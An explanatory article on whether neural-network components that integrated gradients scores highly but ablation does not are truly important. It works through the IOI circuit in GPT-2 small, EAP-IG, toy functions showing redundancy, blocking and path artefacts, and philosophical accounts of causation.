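# Are components flagged by integrated gradients but not by ablation truly important for a task?

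## What do integrated gradients and ablation measure?

Integrated gradients and ablation both score how much a part of a neural network matters for a task. Ablation replaces the part's activation (the numbers it computes for the current input) with a value that carries no information about the task, then measures how much the network's performance drops. Integrated gradients (IG) moves the network step by step from an uninformative reference state to its actual state, and at each step measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the part. Researchers use both methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by how its internal parts work, and they often use IG as a substitute for ablation because it takes less compute.

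Sometimes IG gives a part a high score, but the network answers just as well after a researcher removes it. This can happen in a well-studied case, when GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, is given the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Completing such prompts is called the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to trace how the model does this task. They worked mainly with attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. At the end of the prompt, three of these heads, which they named name-mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

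Such a head's output raises the logit of "Mary" (the model's raw score for that word), so we would expect IG to score the head highly. Yet when *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three heads at once, the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues, using their own prompts, found a 5 percent drop. Either a high IG score would overstate these heads' importance, or the heads contribute to the task in a way that removing them doesn't reveal.

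A component is any part of a network that one can score or remove, such as a head, a neuron, a learned feature, or a connection between two parts. The task metric measures how well the model does the task. For IOI, it is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose performs the task. The IOI circuit proposed by Wang and colleagues has 26 heads. A disputed component is one with a high IG score whose removal, on its own, does not hurt the task metric.

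### Ablation

Write M(x) for the task metric on prompt x, a_i for the activation of component i on that prompt, and r_i for the value that takes its place. The single ablation effect is the difference between two runs of the model:

```
Δ_i = M(x) − M(x, with r_i in place of a_i)
```

After the swap, the model recomputes everything downstream of the component, and researchers usually average Δ_i over many prompts. The value is positive if the component was helping and negative if the model does better without it. For example, the IOI circuit contains two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. The same formula works with other metrics. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort lists of numbers and measured the drop in the share of perfectly sorted lists.

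The result depends on r_i, which the formula leaves open. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, so zeroing a head can also remove something unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are used. In every IOI prompt, one name occurs twice, and the model uses this clue. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved that information, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

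Counterfactual replacement, or activation patching, takes r_i from a run on one altered prompt. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt makes "Mary" a likelier answer than "John". On their prompts, the average logit difference was 3.80 for the clean version and 0.03 for the corrupted one. An activation from the corrupted run is thus normal for the model, since an ordinary sentence produced it, but it contains almost none of the information that determines the answer.

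### From the gradient to integrated gradients

The gradient of the metric with respect to a component's activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the difference between the replacement value and the actual activation estimates the effect of ablation without running the ablation. The estimate would be exact if the metric were a linear function of the activation. But networks are nonlinear, and one kind of nonlinearity makes the estimate especially inaccurate.

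*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Suppose the actual input is x = 2. Setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. The variable is saturated, meaning that it has already had its full effect and a small change does nothing. Real networks saturate too. When *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) traced the output of an image classifier from a blank image to the real one, the score of the correct class rose sharply near the start and barely moved after that.

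IG deals with this by taking the gradient all along the way instead of at the end point alone. It needs a starting state, the baseline, which stands for the absence of information. Let a be the list of actual activations, b the list of their baseline values, and α a dial that runs from 0 to 1. Then

```
IG_i = (a_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(b + α(a − b))/∂a_i dα
```

The score is the component's change from its baseline value to its actual value, multiplied by the average gradient of the metric along the straight line between the two values. In the one-variable network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The change is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the effect of ablating x to 0.

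A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

```
IG_i ≈ (a_i − b_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂M(b + (k/m)(a − b))/∂a_i,   k = 1, …, m
```

The toy example gives 0.8 instead of 1 with five points, and 0.99 with 101 points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation model took up to 1,000.

The baseline in IG has the same role as the replacement value in ablation, and either method gives a component no score if it is already at that value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero and a patient's reading is zero, the factor a_i − b_i is zero, so blood sugar gets no score even though the reading would be fatal. Ablating the reading to zero would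 change nothing either. The two methods can be compared fairly only when the baseline and the replacement value match.

Two properties of IG bear on disputed components. The first is attribution completeness, which means that the scores of all the variables add up to M(a) − M(b), the difference in the metric between the actual state and the baseline. For example, scores for the input embeddings (the vectors that encode the words) of the IOI prompts above, with the corrupted prompt as baseline, would add up to 3.80 − 0.03 = 3.77 points of logit difference. The sum is also a check on m, since more points are needed if the total doesn't match this difference. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), attribution completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Single ablation effects don't have this property, and can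 add up to much less than the model's whole performance, or to more.

The other property is that a variable gets a score of zero if the function never depends on it, so a component with no connection to the output cannot get a high score. However, "never" covers every possible state of the network. A component that affects the metric only in an intermediate state, and not on the actual prompt, can still get a nonzero score.

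The IG formula corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists studied such rules as ways to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In 2004 Eric Friedman showed that the rules that satisfy attribution completeness, a zero score for unused variables and a linearity condition are path methods, which accumulate gradients along some route from the baseline to the actual state. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to deep networks and argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two variables with identical roles and values.

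That is a good argument for choosing IG over other single-path methods, but a weaker argument that IG is the correct measure of importance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, including the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches variables on one at a time in every possible order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, adds that each uniqueness proof for IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. None of the axioms concerns what happens when someone removes a component.

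### Why circuit researchers use gradients at all

The most direct way to find out what happens when a component is removed is to remove it and run the model. This takes little compute for attention heads, since GPT-2 small has only 144 of them. But circuit researchers also want to know about the connections, or edges, which show which head's output matters to which later component. Every component in a transformer reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, so there are far more edges than heads. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Testing an edge takes one run of the model per prompt, so testing them all on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs, even though GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards.

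Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with edge attribution patching (EAP). They start from the ablation effect of one edge under counterfactual replacement and keep only the first-order term of its Taylor expansion, which is the straight-line estimate described above. For an edge from component u to component v,

```
EAP(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(x)
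```

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇_v L(x) is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v. The loss is the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score predicts that corrupting the edge would lower the metric. Scoring all the edges takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the clean prompt. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

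EAP takes its gradient at a single point, so it fails under saturation, as the plain gradient does. It also fails completely with one popular loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores 0.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over a series of blended inputs. Let e be the embeddings of the clean prompt and e′ those of the corrupted one:

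```
EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)),   k = 1, …, m
```

Integrated gradients can mix the embeddings of "John" and "Sally" because they are lists of numbers, even though no real sentence lies halfway between the two. With m = 5, the value Hanna and colleagues chose, the model first runs on a prompt whose second name is one fifth "John" and four fifths "Sally", then on one with two fifths "John", and so on up to the clean prompt. This takes about five times as much computation as EAP, but still far less than 32,491 separate ablations. On their six tasks, it generally gave circuits at least as faithful to the model's behaviour as EAP's.

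The EAP-IG formula differs from textbook IG because it interpolates only the embeddings linearly. A head's output may change unevenly as the prompts are blended, perhaps hardly at all until the name is mostly "John" and then abruptly. The formula still multiplies each head's total change by an evenly weighted average gradient, so attribution completeness does not carry over to EAP-IG's edge scores.

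Because the blending happens at the input, it changes all the internal components that respond to the altered name together. At the first step, integrated gradients measures a name-mover head's gradient while the other heads are also working from a name that is mostly "Sally". Single ablation changes one component and lets the others work from the clean prompt, so it never produces this joint state. A variant by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) interpolates internal activations instead, one layer at a time, which takes more compute for deeper models.

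Integrated gradients (IG) can also give each component its own path, moving it alone from its baseline to its actual value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along this path gives the difference in the metric between the two ends. If the baseline is also the replacement value used in ablation, that difference is the single ablation effect, so an accurately computed IG score of this kind cannot produce a disputed component. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied this version to small transformers that had learned to match brackets, using the mean activation as the baseline and 32 points on the path. Its scores correlated with the measured mean-ablation effects at above 0.9995 in every training run.

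## When can the two methods disagree?

A component's integrated-gradients (IG) score equals the effect of ablating it alone if IG varies only that component and uses the ablation's replacement value as its baseline. The two scores can therefore differ only if IG also varies other components or uses a different baseline.

### Why the scores match on a component's own path

Take one prompt x, and let g_i(t) be the task metric when component i has the value t. Components upstream of i or parallel to it keep their ordinary values, and everything downstream recomputes, just as in ablation. Then g_i(a_i) is the metric of the intact model, and g_i(r_i) is the metric after ablation. With r_i as the baseline, the IG score along the component's own path is

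```
own-path IG_i = (a_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ g_i′(r_i + α(a_i − r_i)) dα
              = g_i(a_i) − g_i(r_i)
              = M(x) − M(x, with r_i in place of a_i)
              = Δ_i
```

The second line follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the rest is substitution. An attention head outputs a vector rather than a single number, so the multiplication becomes a dot product, but the argument is the same. The argument also holds for ReLU functions, even though their gradient is undefined at the corners. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the standard treatment, which requires the gradient to exist only almost everywhere along the path.

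The proof also works for a group of components. If all the neurons in a layer move together from their replacement values to their actual values, their IG scores add up to the effect of ablating the whole layer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) derives this from attribution completeness. But each neuron's score is only a share of that total, and may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

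In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann compared own-path IG with a single-gradient estimate, which takes less compute because it uses only the gradient at the actual activation. Across five bracket-matching transformers with ten components each, the single-gradient estimate's correlation with the measured ablation effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three of the five. Own-path IG's correlation was at least 0.9995. McCann repeated the comparison on Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, by ablating each of its six blocks on eight passages of text. IG's correlation was 0.98, while the single-gradient estimate's was 0.05 and its predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. McCann's explanation is that the gradient of a fully trained model is small and noisy, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

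McCann points out that the match behind the high correlations is a mathematical identity, and calls the tests built on it tautological. The tests show that a sum over 32 points approximates the integral well, but they would give the same results even if the researcher had misunderstood what every component does. Since the two quantities are equal in theory, the remaining gap on Pythia-70m should be numerical error.

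Own-path IG therefore provides no independent check on ablation. It also takes more compute, since 32 points require 32 forward and backward passes per component, while ablation requires one forward pass. Gradients attract circuit researchers because they save compute by scoring many components in the same run, which usually means moving those components together.

### Which published methods use an own path?

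Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", their formula moves one neuron from 0 to its actual value in 20 steps, holds the others fixed, and integrates the gradient of the probability of "Dublin". The neuron's score therefore estimates how much setting it to zero would lower that probability.

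Dai and colleagues tested the neurons they had found, about four per fact, by setting them to zero. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent for neurons chosen by their activation alone. Part of this result follows from the identity, because the selection already favoured neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The test also shows that the effect persists when several of them are zeroed together. But own-path scores, like single ablation, can miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons were enough to produce "Dublin", both would score close to 0.

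The variant in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. Its components are features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. People can often interpret these features. Marks, Rager and colleagues want to estimate the effect of replacing one feature, and their IG formula looks like an own path. To save compute, however, they apply it in parallel to features that do not depend on each other. Hanna and colleagues explain that this means going through the model one sublayer at a time, for example one block of attention heads, and interpolating everything in that sublayer together.

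Features in the same sublayer cannot feed into each other, but they can still interact in later layers. If those layers need only one of two features, the gradient of each depends on how far the other has moved. Marks and colleagues compute their scores by moving the features in each sublayer together, so the scores equal the effects of ablating single features only if such interactions are weak. On 30 prompts about subject–verb agreement, ten-step IG came significantly closer to the exact effects than the single gradient did, so moving the features together evidently did not spoil the estimates there.

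Other methods change many components together, so their scores need not match the effect of ablating a single component. EAP-IG changes every component that responds to the altered word. AutoCircuit, a software package from 2024, interpolates all of the model's nodes at once, according to Hanna and colleagues' analysis of its code. Two older methods for hidden neurons, the conductance of *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) and the Neuron Integrated Gradients of *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), move the input from a baseline to its actual value and track the neurons along the way. Neuron Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change during that step. This preserves completeness, meaning that the attributions across a layer add up to the total change in the model's output, whereas EAP-IG does not preserve it.

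### Differences that have nothing to do with the path

Even own-path IG can differ from ablation if IG starts from a baseline b_i and ablation inserts a different value r_i. The IG score is then g_i(a_i) − g_i(b_i), which differs from the ablation effect by g_i(r_i) − g_i(b_i). For example, a head that supplies later layers with a nearly constant offset gets a high IG score from a zero baseline, but mean ablation has almost no effect because it replaces the head's output with nearly the same output.

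The two methods can also disagree when they are applied to different metrics. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.9 to 0.6, IG on the probability gives the neuron a score of 0.3, but the model's accuracy doesn't change because "Dublin" is still its top answer. IG can't be applied to accuracy, which changes in jumps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Anyone who compares IG scores with a drop in accuracy, such as the share of perfectly sorted lists that Ye measured, is therefore comparing effects on two different metrics.

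The two methods can also disagree because of numerical error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures this error for each input as the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output. Circuit researchers often accept a coarse approximation of the integral. On three tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG gave similarly faithful circuits with any number of steps above two. They suggest that choosing edges may not require an accurate integral, and that the clean and corrupted activations probably lie close together. Scores that are accurate enough to select a circuit can still be poor estimates of the effect of removing a single edge.

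### What a joint path adds

With the same baseline, the same metric and an exact integral, a joint path can still give a high score to a component whose removal does nothing. Two components, x1 and x2, are enough to show how. Let both have the actual value 1 and the baseline value 0, and let ablation also set them to 0. Ablation can then put the network into only four states, which are the corners of a square. The metric has these values at the corners for three simple functions:

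| Task metric | Both present | Only x1 | Only x2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1(1 − x2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1·x2(1 − x2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IG follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and uses the gradient at points like (0.3, 0.3), which no ablation produces. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) interprets the score as an average of small causal effects along this line. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), Liu, Ganguli and colleagues describe each step as a comparison between one component taking the next small step and keeping its previous value. Ablation instead makes one large change to a component while the others stay at their actual values.

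#### Redundancy

In min(1, x1 + x2), either component alone can bring the metric to its maximum of 1. Along the diagonal, both components equal α, so the metric is 2α until α reaches 1/2 and then stays at 1. The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x1 gets a score of 1/2. By symmetry, x2 also gets 1/2.

Removing either x1 or x2 alone leaves the metric at 1, so both single ablation effects are 0. Removing both lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the joint ablation effect is 1, which IG divides equally between the two components. The conditional ablation effect of x1 is also 1, because once x2 is removed, the metric depends entirely on x1. If IG varied only x1 and kept x2 fixed at 1, x1 would score 0, because the metric would stay at its maximum along the whole path.

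Liu and colleagues analyse a similar but smooth function, a + b − ab. When a and b are both 1, IG again gives each 1/2, and removing either one changes nothing. They split the small network that computes this function into four routes. Each input reaches the output both directly and through a unit that computes the product ab, which the network then subtracts. Removing one route at a time counts the product twice, so the four effects add up to 0. Restoring one route at a time to an otherwise ablated network never counts the product, so the effects add up to 2. The network's actual output is 1. IG's scores also add up to 1, because IG assigns half of the product's effect to each of the two routes through it.

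When two components are redundant, the effects of ablating each one separately can sum to zero even though the two components together produce the entire result. The IG scores better reflect what the components do together, but they don't show that either one could produce the result alone.

#### A blocked component

In x1(1 − x2), the second component controls how much x1 affects the metric. The metric equals x1 when x2 is 0, but x1 has no effect when x2 is 1, as it is on the actual input.

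The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 − x2, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the diagonal, so x1 gets the average, 1/2, as its score. The gradient with respect to x2 is −x1, which averages −1/2, so x2 gets −1/2. The scores add up to 0, as attribution completeness requires, because the metric is 0 at both ends of the path. Removing x1 alone or both x1 and x2 leaves the metric at 0. Removing only x2 opens the gate and raises the metric to 1, and then removing x1 lowers it back to 0.

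The score of x1 reflects the early part of the path, where x1 had begun to rise and the gate was still mostly open. The scores also depend on the path. If x1 moved all the way before x2 changed, x1 would score 1 and x2 would score −1. If x2 moved first, both would score 0, because the gate would shut before x1 changed. The straight-line path gives the average of these two results.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes an axiom against such offsetting scores, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in the output. Ordinary IG violates it here because the absolute values, 1/2 and 1/2, add up to 1 while the output has not changed. The paper instead proposes Geodesic IG, which replaces the straight line with the shortest path under a distance derived from the model, and proves that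 this path satisfies the axiom under certain smoothness conditions. But for x1(1 − x2), the axiom would force both scores to 0, which fits the ablation result for x1 but misses that x2 is holding the metric down.

#### A path artefact

The function x1·x2(1 − x2) is 0 whenever x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, so no combination of removals changes the metric. It can be positive between those values. For example, it is 1/4 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 1/2.

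IG's path passes through this region. The gradient with respect to x1 is x2(1 − x2), which is α − α² along the diagonal and integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The gradient with respect to x2 is x1(1 − 2·x2), which is α − 2α² along the diagonal and integrates to 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The scores again add up to 0. No-Cancellation Completeness would require both scores to be 0, which seems right in this case because ablation shows no effect for them to represent.

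In a language model, integrated gradients could flag a component that ablation does not if the component responded to a half-and-half blend of "John" and "Sally" but had no effect with either name alone. No text contains such a blend, so training does not directly push the model to handle it sensibly.

Artefacts of this kind are impossible if the metric is linear in each component's value while the others stay fixed. Under that condition, by a result that Liu and colleagues use, the IG score equals the component's Shapley value, which is an average of its removal effects over all combinations of the other components. If those effects are all 0, the score must be 0 too. The gate function x1(1 − x2) meets the condition, so x1's score of 1/2 had to correspond to some removal effect, which appears once x2 is removed. The artefact function does not meet the condition because it curves as x2 changes,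 and real networks don't meet it in general either.

Whether a component counts as a path artefact also depends on the replacement values. Suppose x2 averages 1/2 over the reference prompts and a researcher mean-ablates it. This raises the metric from 0 to 1/4, and removing x1 afterwards brings it back to 0. With the new baseline, IG still gives x1 a score of 1/6, but x1 is now a blocked component. To show that a score is an artefact, a researcher would therefore have to state which replacement values were used.

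Joint paths can also produce the opposite error, where IG assigns a score of 0 to a component that the task depends on. In x1(2·x2 − 1), the gradient with respect to x1 rises from −1 to 1 along the diagonal and averages 0, so x1 gets a score of 0. Yet removing x1 lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

### What averages and signs can hide

IG and ablation can also appear to disagree about a component even when their scores match on every prompt. Suppose the component raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, and both methods measure this correctly. If the researcher averages the ablation effects but takes the root mean square of the IG scores (the square root of the average squared score), the component gets 0 for ablation and 1 for IG. Summarising both sets of scores the same way removes the disagreement.

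If a component always favours plural verbs, zero ablation on prompts with equally many singular and plural subjects would show that it strongly affects each answer but gives no overall advantage. Marks and colleagues average the signed scores across prompts before applying a threshold to the absolute value, so they would drop this component. For texts without a fixed template, they first add up a feature's scores over all positions in the text, where scores of opposite sign can also cancel. The root mean square avoids this cancellation, but it turns random variation into a positive score, so a component with erratic effects can rank above one that helps a little on every prompt.

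Cancellation can occur within a single prompt if a researcher scores a component by its connections. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and examined a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". The neuron reaches the outputs by 16,384 paths through the next two layers, and on these images the positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. Summing the signed contributions gives the neuron a score near 0, whereas summing their absolute values would make it look important.

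The remaining case involves no cancellation. A component that lowers the metric by 1 on every prompt has an IG score of −1 on its own path and a single ablation effect of −1. Many circuit methods rank components by absolute score, so they place this one near the top, even though removing it improves performance. It counts as a disputed component under the definition used here, although both methods give it the same score.

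Hanna and colleagues deliberately rank edges by absolute score. They write that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores would give a circuit that does the task better but leaves out important parts that work against the right answer, such as the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the right name's logit. They suspect something similar happened in one of their own experiments, where GPT-2 small had to name the category a word belongs to. An EAP-IG circuit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence performed better than the circuits built from actual patching effects, possibly because it lacked important heads that hurt performance.

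A component can thus combine a high reported IG score with a harmless removal in five ways, even when the baseline, the metric and the numerical precision are not at fault:

| Case | Example | IG score | Single ablation effect | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant component | x1 in min(1, x1 + x2) | 1/2 | 0 | Removing both components lowers the metric by 1 |
| Blocked component | x1 in x1(1 − x2) | 1/2 | 0 | Removing both changes nothing, but removing x1 after x2 lowers the metric by 1 |
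| Path artefact | x1 in x1·x2(1 − x2) | 1/6 | 0 | No combination of removals changes the metric |
| Cancellation across prompts | Helps half of the prompts by 1, hurts half by 1 | 1 (root mean square) | 0 (mean) | The effect on each single prompt is 1 or −1 |
| Negative component | Lowers the metric by 1 on every prompt | −1 (1 in absolute value) | −1 | Removing it improves performance |

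## What could "truly important" mean?

A redundant component, a blocked component and a path artefact can all have a high integrated-gradients (IG) score, even though removing any one of them changes nothing. Whether they are important depends on what "important" means. It could mean that the task fails without the component, that the task would fail without it if other parts of the network were different, that it belongs to a set of components that can do the task, or that it accounts for a share of the total effect. Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed similar ideas in theories of causation, and some of their examples have the same structure as the functions min(1, x1 + x2), x1(1 − x2) and x1·x2(1 − x2).

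### The task fails without the component

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on C if E would happen with C but not without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and single ablation applies it to a network. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how language models make verbs agree with their subjects, uses a strict version in which a component is necessary if mean ablation nearly eliminates the model's preference for the right verb form.

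The but-for test is the right one for someone planning to delete or edit a component, because it measures the effect of that change. By this test, x1 is unimportant in all three functions. But in min(1, x1 + x2), x2 is unimportant too, so neither input explains why the metric is 1.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Because the bottle would have broken without any one throw, neither throw passes the but-for test, even though nothing else hit the bottle.

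Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argued that interpretability research has this problem too, because a search that tests neurons one at a time misses both members of a redundant pair. Mueller warned that accepting a few misses for a faster search could bias the results, because networks may encode some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, and single ablation would miss those kinds in particular. But Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still has a measurable effect.

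In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller compares this to backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head is missing, and writes that simple ablation would find the original head and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup recovers only part of the lost performance, but if it recovers all of it, ablation misses both heads.

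The but-for test also depends on what one measures. Mueller examined a feature in Pythia-70m that helps the model continue numbered lists. The circuit that Marks and colleagues had found for this behaviour showed nothing feeding into the feature, because their method kept only components with a large enough effect on the model's output. Mueller reran the method with the feature's own activation as the metric and found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These features help explain how the model recognises such a list, even though their effect on the final answer was too small for the original search to include them.

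### The task fails without it under some contingency

A natural repair is to repeat the but-for test under changed circumstances. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. The equivalent for a network is the conditional ablation effect. In min(1, x1 + x2), this effect is 1 for x1 with x2 ablated. Anyone planning further changes to the network needs to know this, since pruning x2 would make x1 indispensable.

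However, the criterion is too broad if every contingency counts. In x1(1 − x2), the blocked component x1 would qualify because it affects the metric once x2 is removed, even though it did nothing to make the actual metric 0.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that restricts the contingencies. A set of variables X, with their actual values, is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

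1. X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Under some permitted contingency, changing X prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The three versions of the definition differ in their second condition. The original version, from 2001, lets one change other variables, as long as the outcome still occurs when X keeps its actual values. The updated version, from 2005, adds that the outcome must also still occur when one makes only some of those changes. The modified version, from Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, only lets one hold other variables at their actual values while changing X.

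The 2001 version needed repair because it can count a blocked component as a cause. In an example that Halpern discusses, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. Under the updated definition it is not a cause, because without C's shot, and with B still not shooting, the prisoner would have lived even though the gun was loaded. The loaded gun is like a blocked component in a network where another component produces the right answer. Only the 2001 version would count the blocked component as a cause of that answer. In x1(1 − x2) by itself, x1 is not a cause under any version, because removing it can never raise the metric above 0.

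The versions also disagree about redundancy. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes and somebody drops a match, and either alone would have started a forest fire. The fire is the maximum of two yes-or-no variables, which has the same four corner values as min(1, x1 + x2). Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning and the match are each a cause. The modified definition does not allow the contingency without the match, because somebody did drop it, so the cause is the pair and each event is only "part of a cause". Halpern sees this as an advantage because it distinguishes a fire that either event could have started alone from a fire that needed both, where each event is a cause by itself.

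In cases of preemption, what counts as a cause depends largely on which variables the causal model includes. If it records only who threw, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If we then hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, false, and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not. A circuit researcher can do the same by ablating a component while holding its backup at the output it had in the intact run.

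Adding variables to a causal model can also change how a definition treats redundant causes. If the forest-fire model records whether the lightning, the match or both started the fire, the lightning and the match each become a full cause even under the modified definition. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but by a different mechanism. This result would be more useful to a researcher who wants to know how a network reached its answer than to one who only wants to know whether the answer survives ablation. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by their usefulness. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition for network predictions because it avoids known problems with preemption and is easier to compute.

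#### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a number:

```
degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)
```

A component's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the component. A component that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because changing that one vote would reverse the result. After an 11–0 win, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

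In min(1, x1 + x2), one must remove x2 before the metric depends on x1, so k is 1 and x1 has a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition of cause, but the figure doesn't depend on that choice. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead divides responsibility by the total number of variables one has to change. Since x1 is one of two, it again gets 1/2.

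The number gives more information than a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. If each of three interchangeable parts has a responsibility of 1/3, the system survives the loss of any two. The number also fits ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes experiments in which it was better than the but-for test at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group.

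Preemption again makes the result depend on a modelling choice. Suzy's responsibility is 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy's rock misses, and 1/2 if we don't. Chockler and Halpern point out that allowing it may be unreasonable, because Billy's aim is perfect. Holding a backup head at its old output while ablating the main head raises the same doubt, since the network never enters that state by itself.

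### The component belongs to a set that suffices

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

In min(1, x1 + x2), x1 alone is enough for a metric of 1, so x1 passes the NESS test, as does x2. In x1(1 − x2), the presence of x2 is enough to keep the metric at 0 regardless of x1, so x1 is never a necessary element. In x1·x2(1 − x2), the metric is 0 under every combination of removals, so no component is needed for that result. These results match those of the updated Halpern-Pearl definition. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl one, and these conditions hold in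 all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

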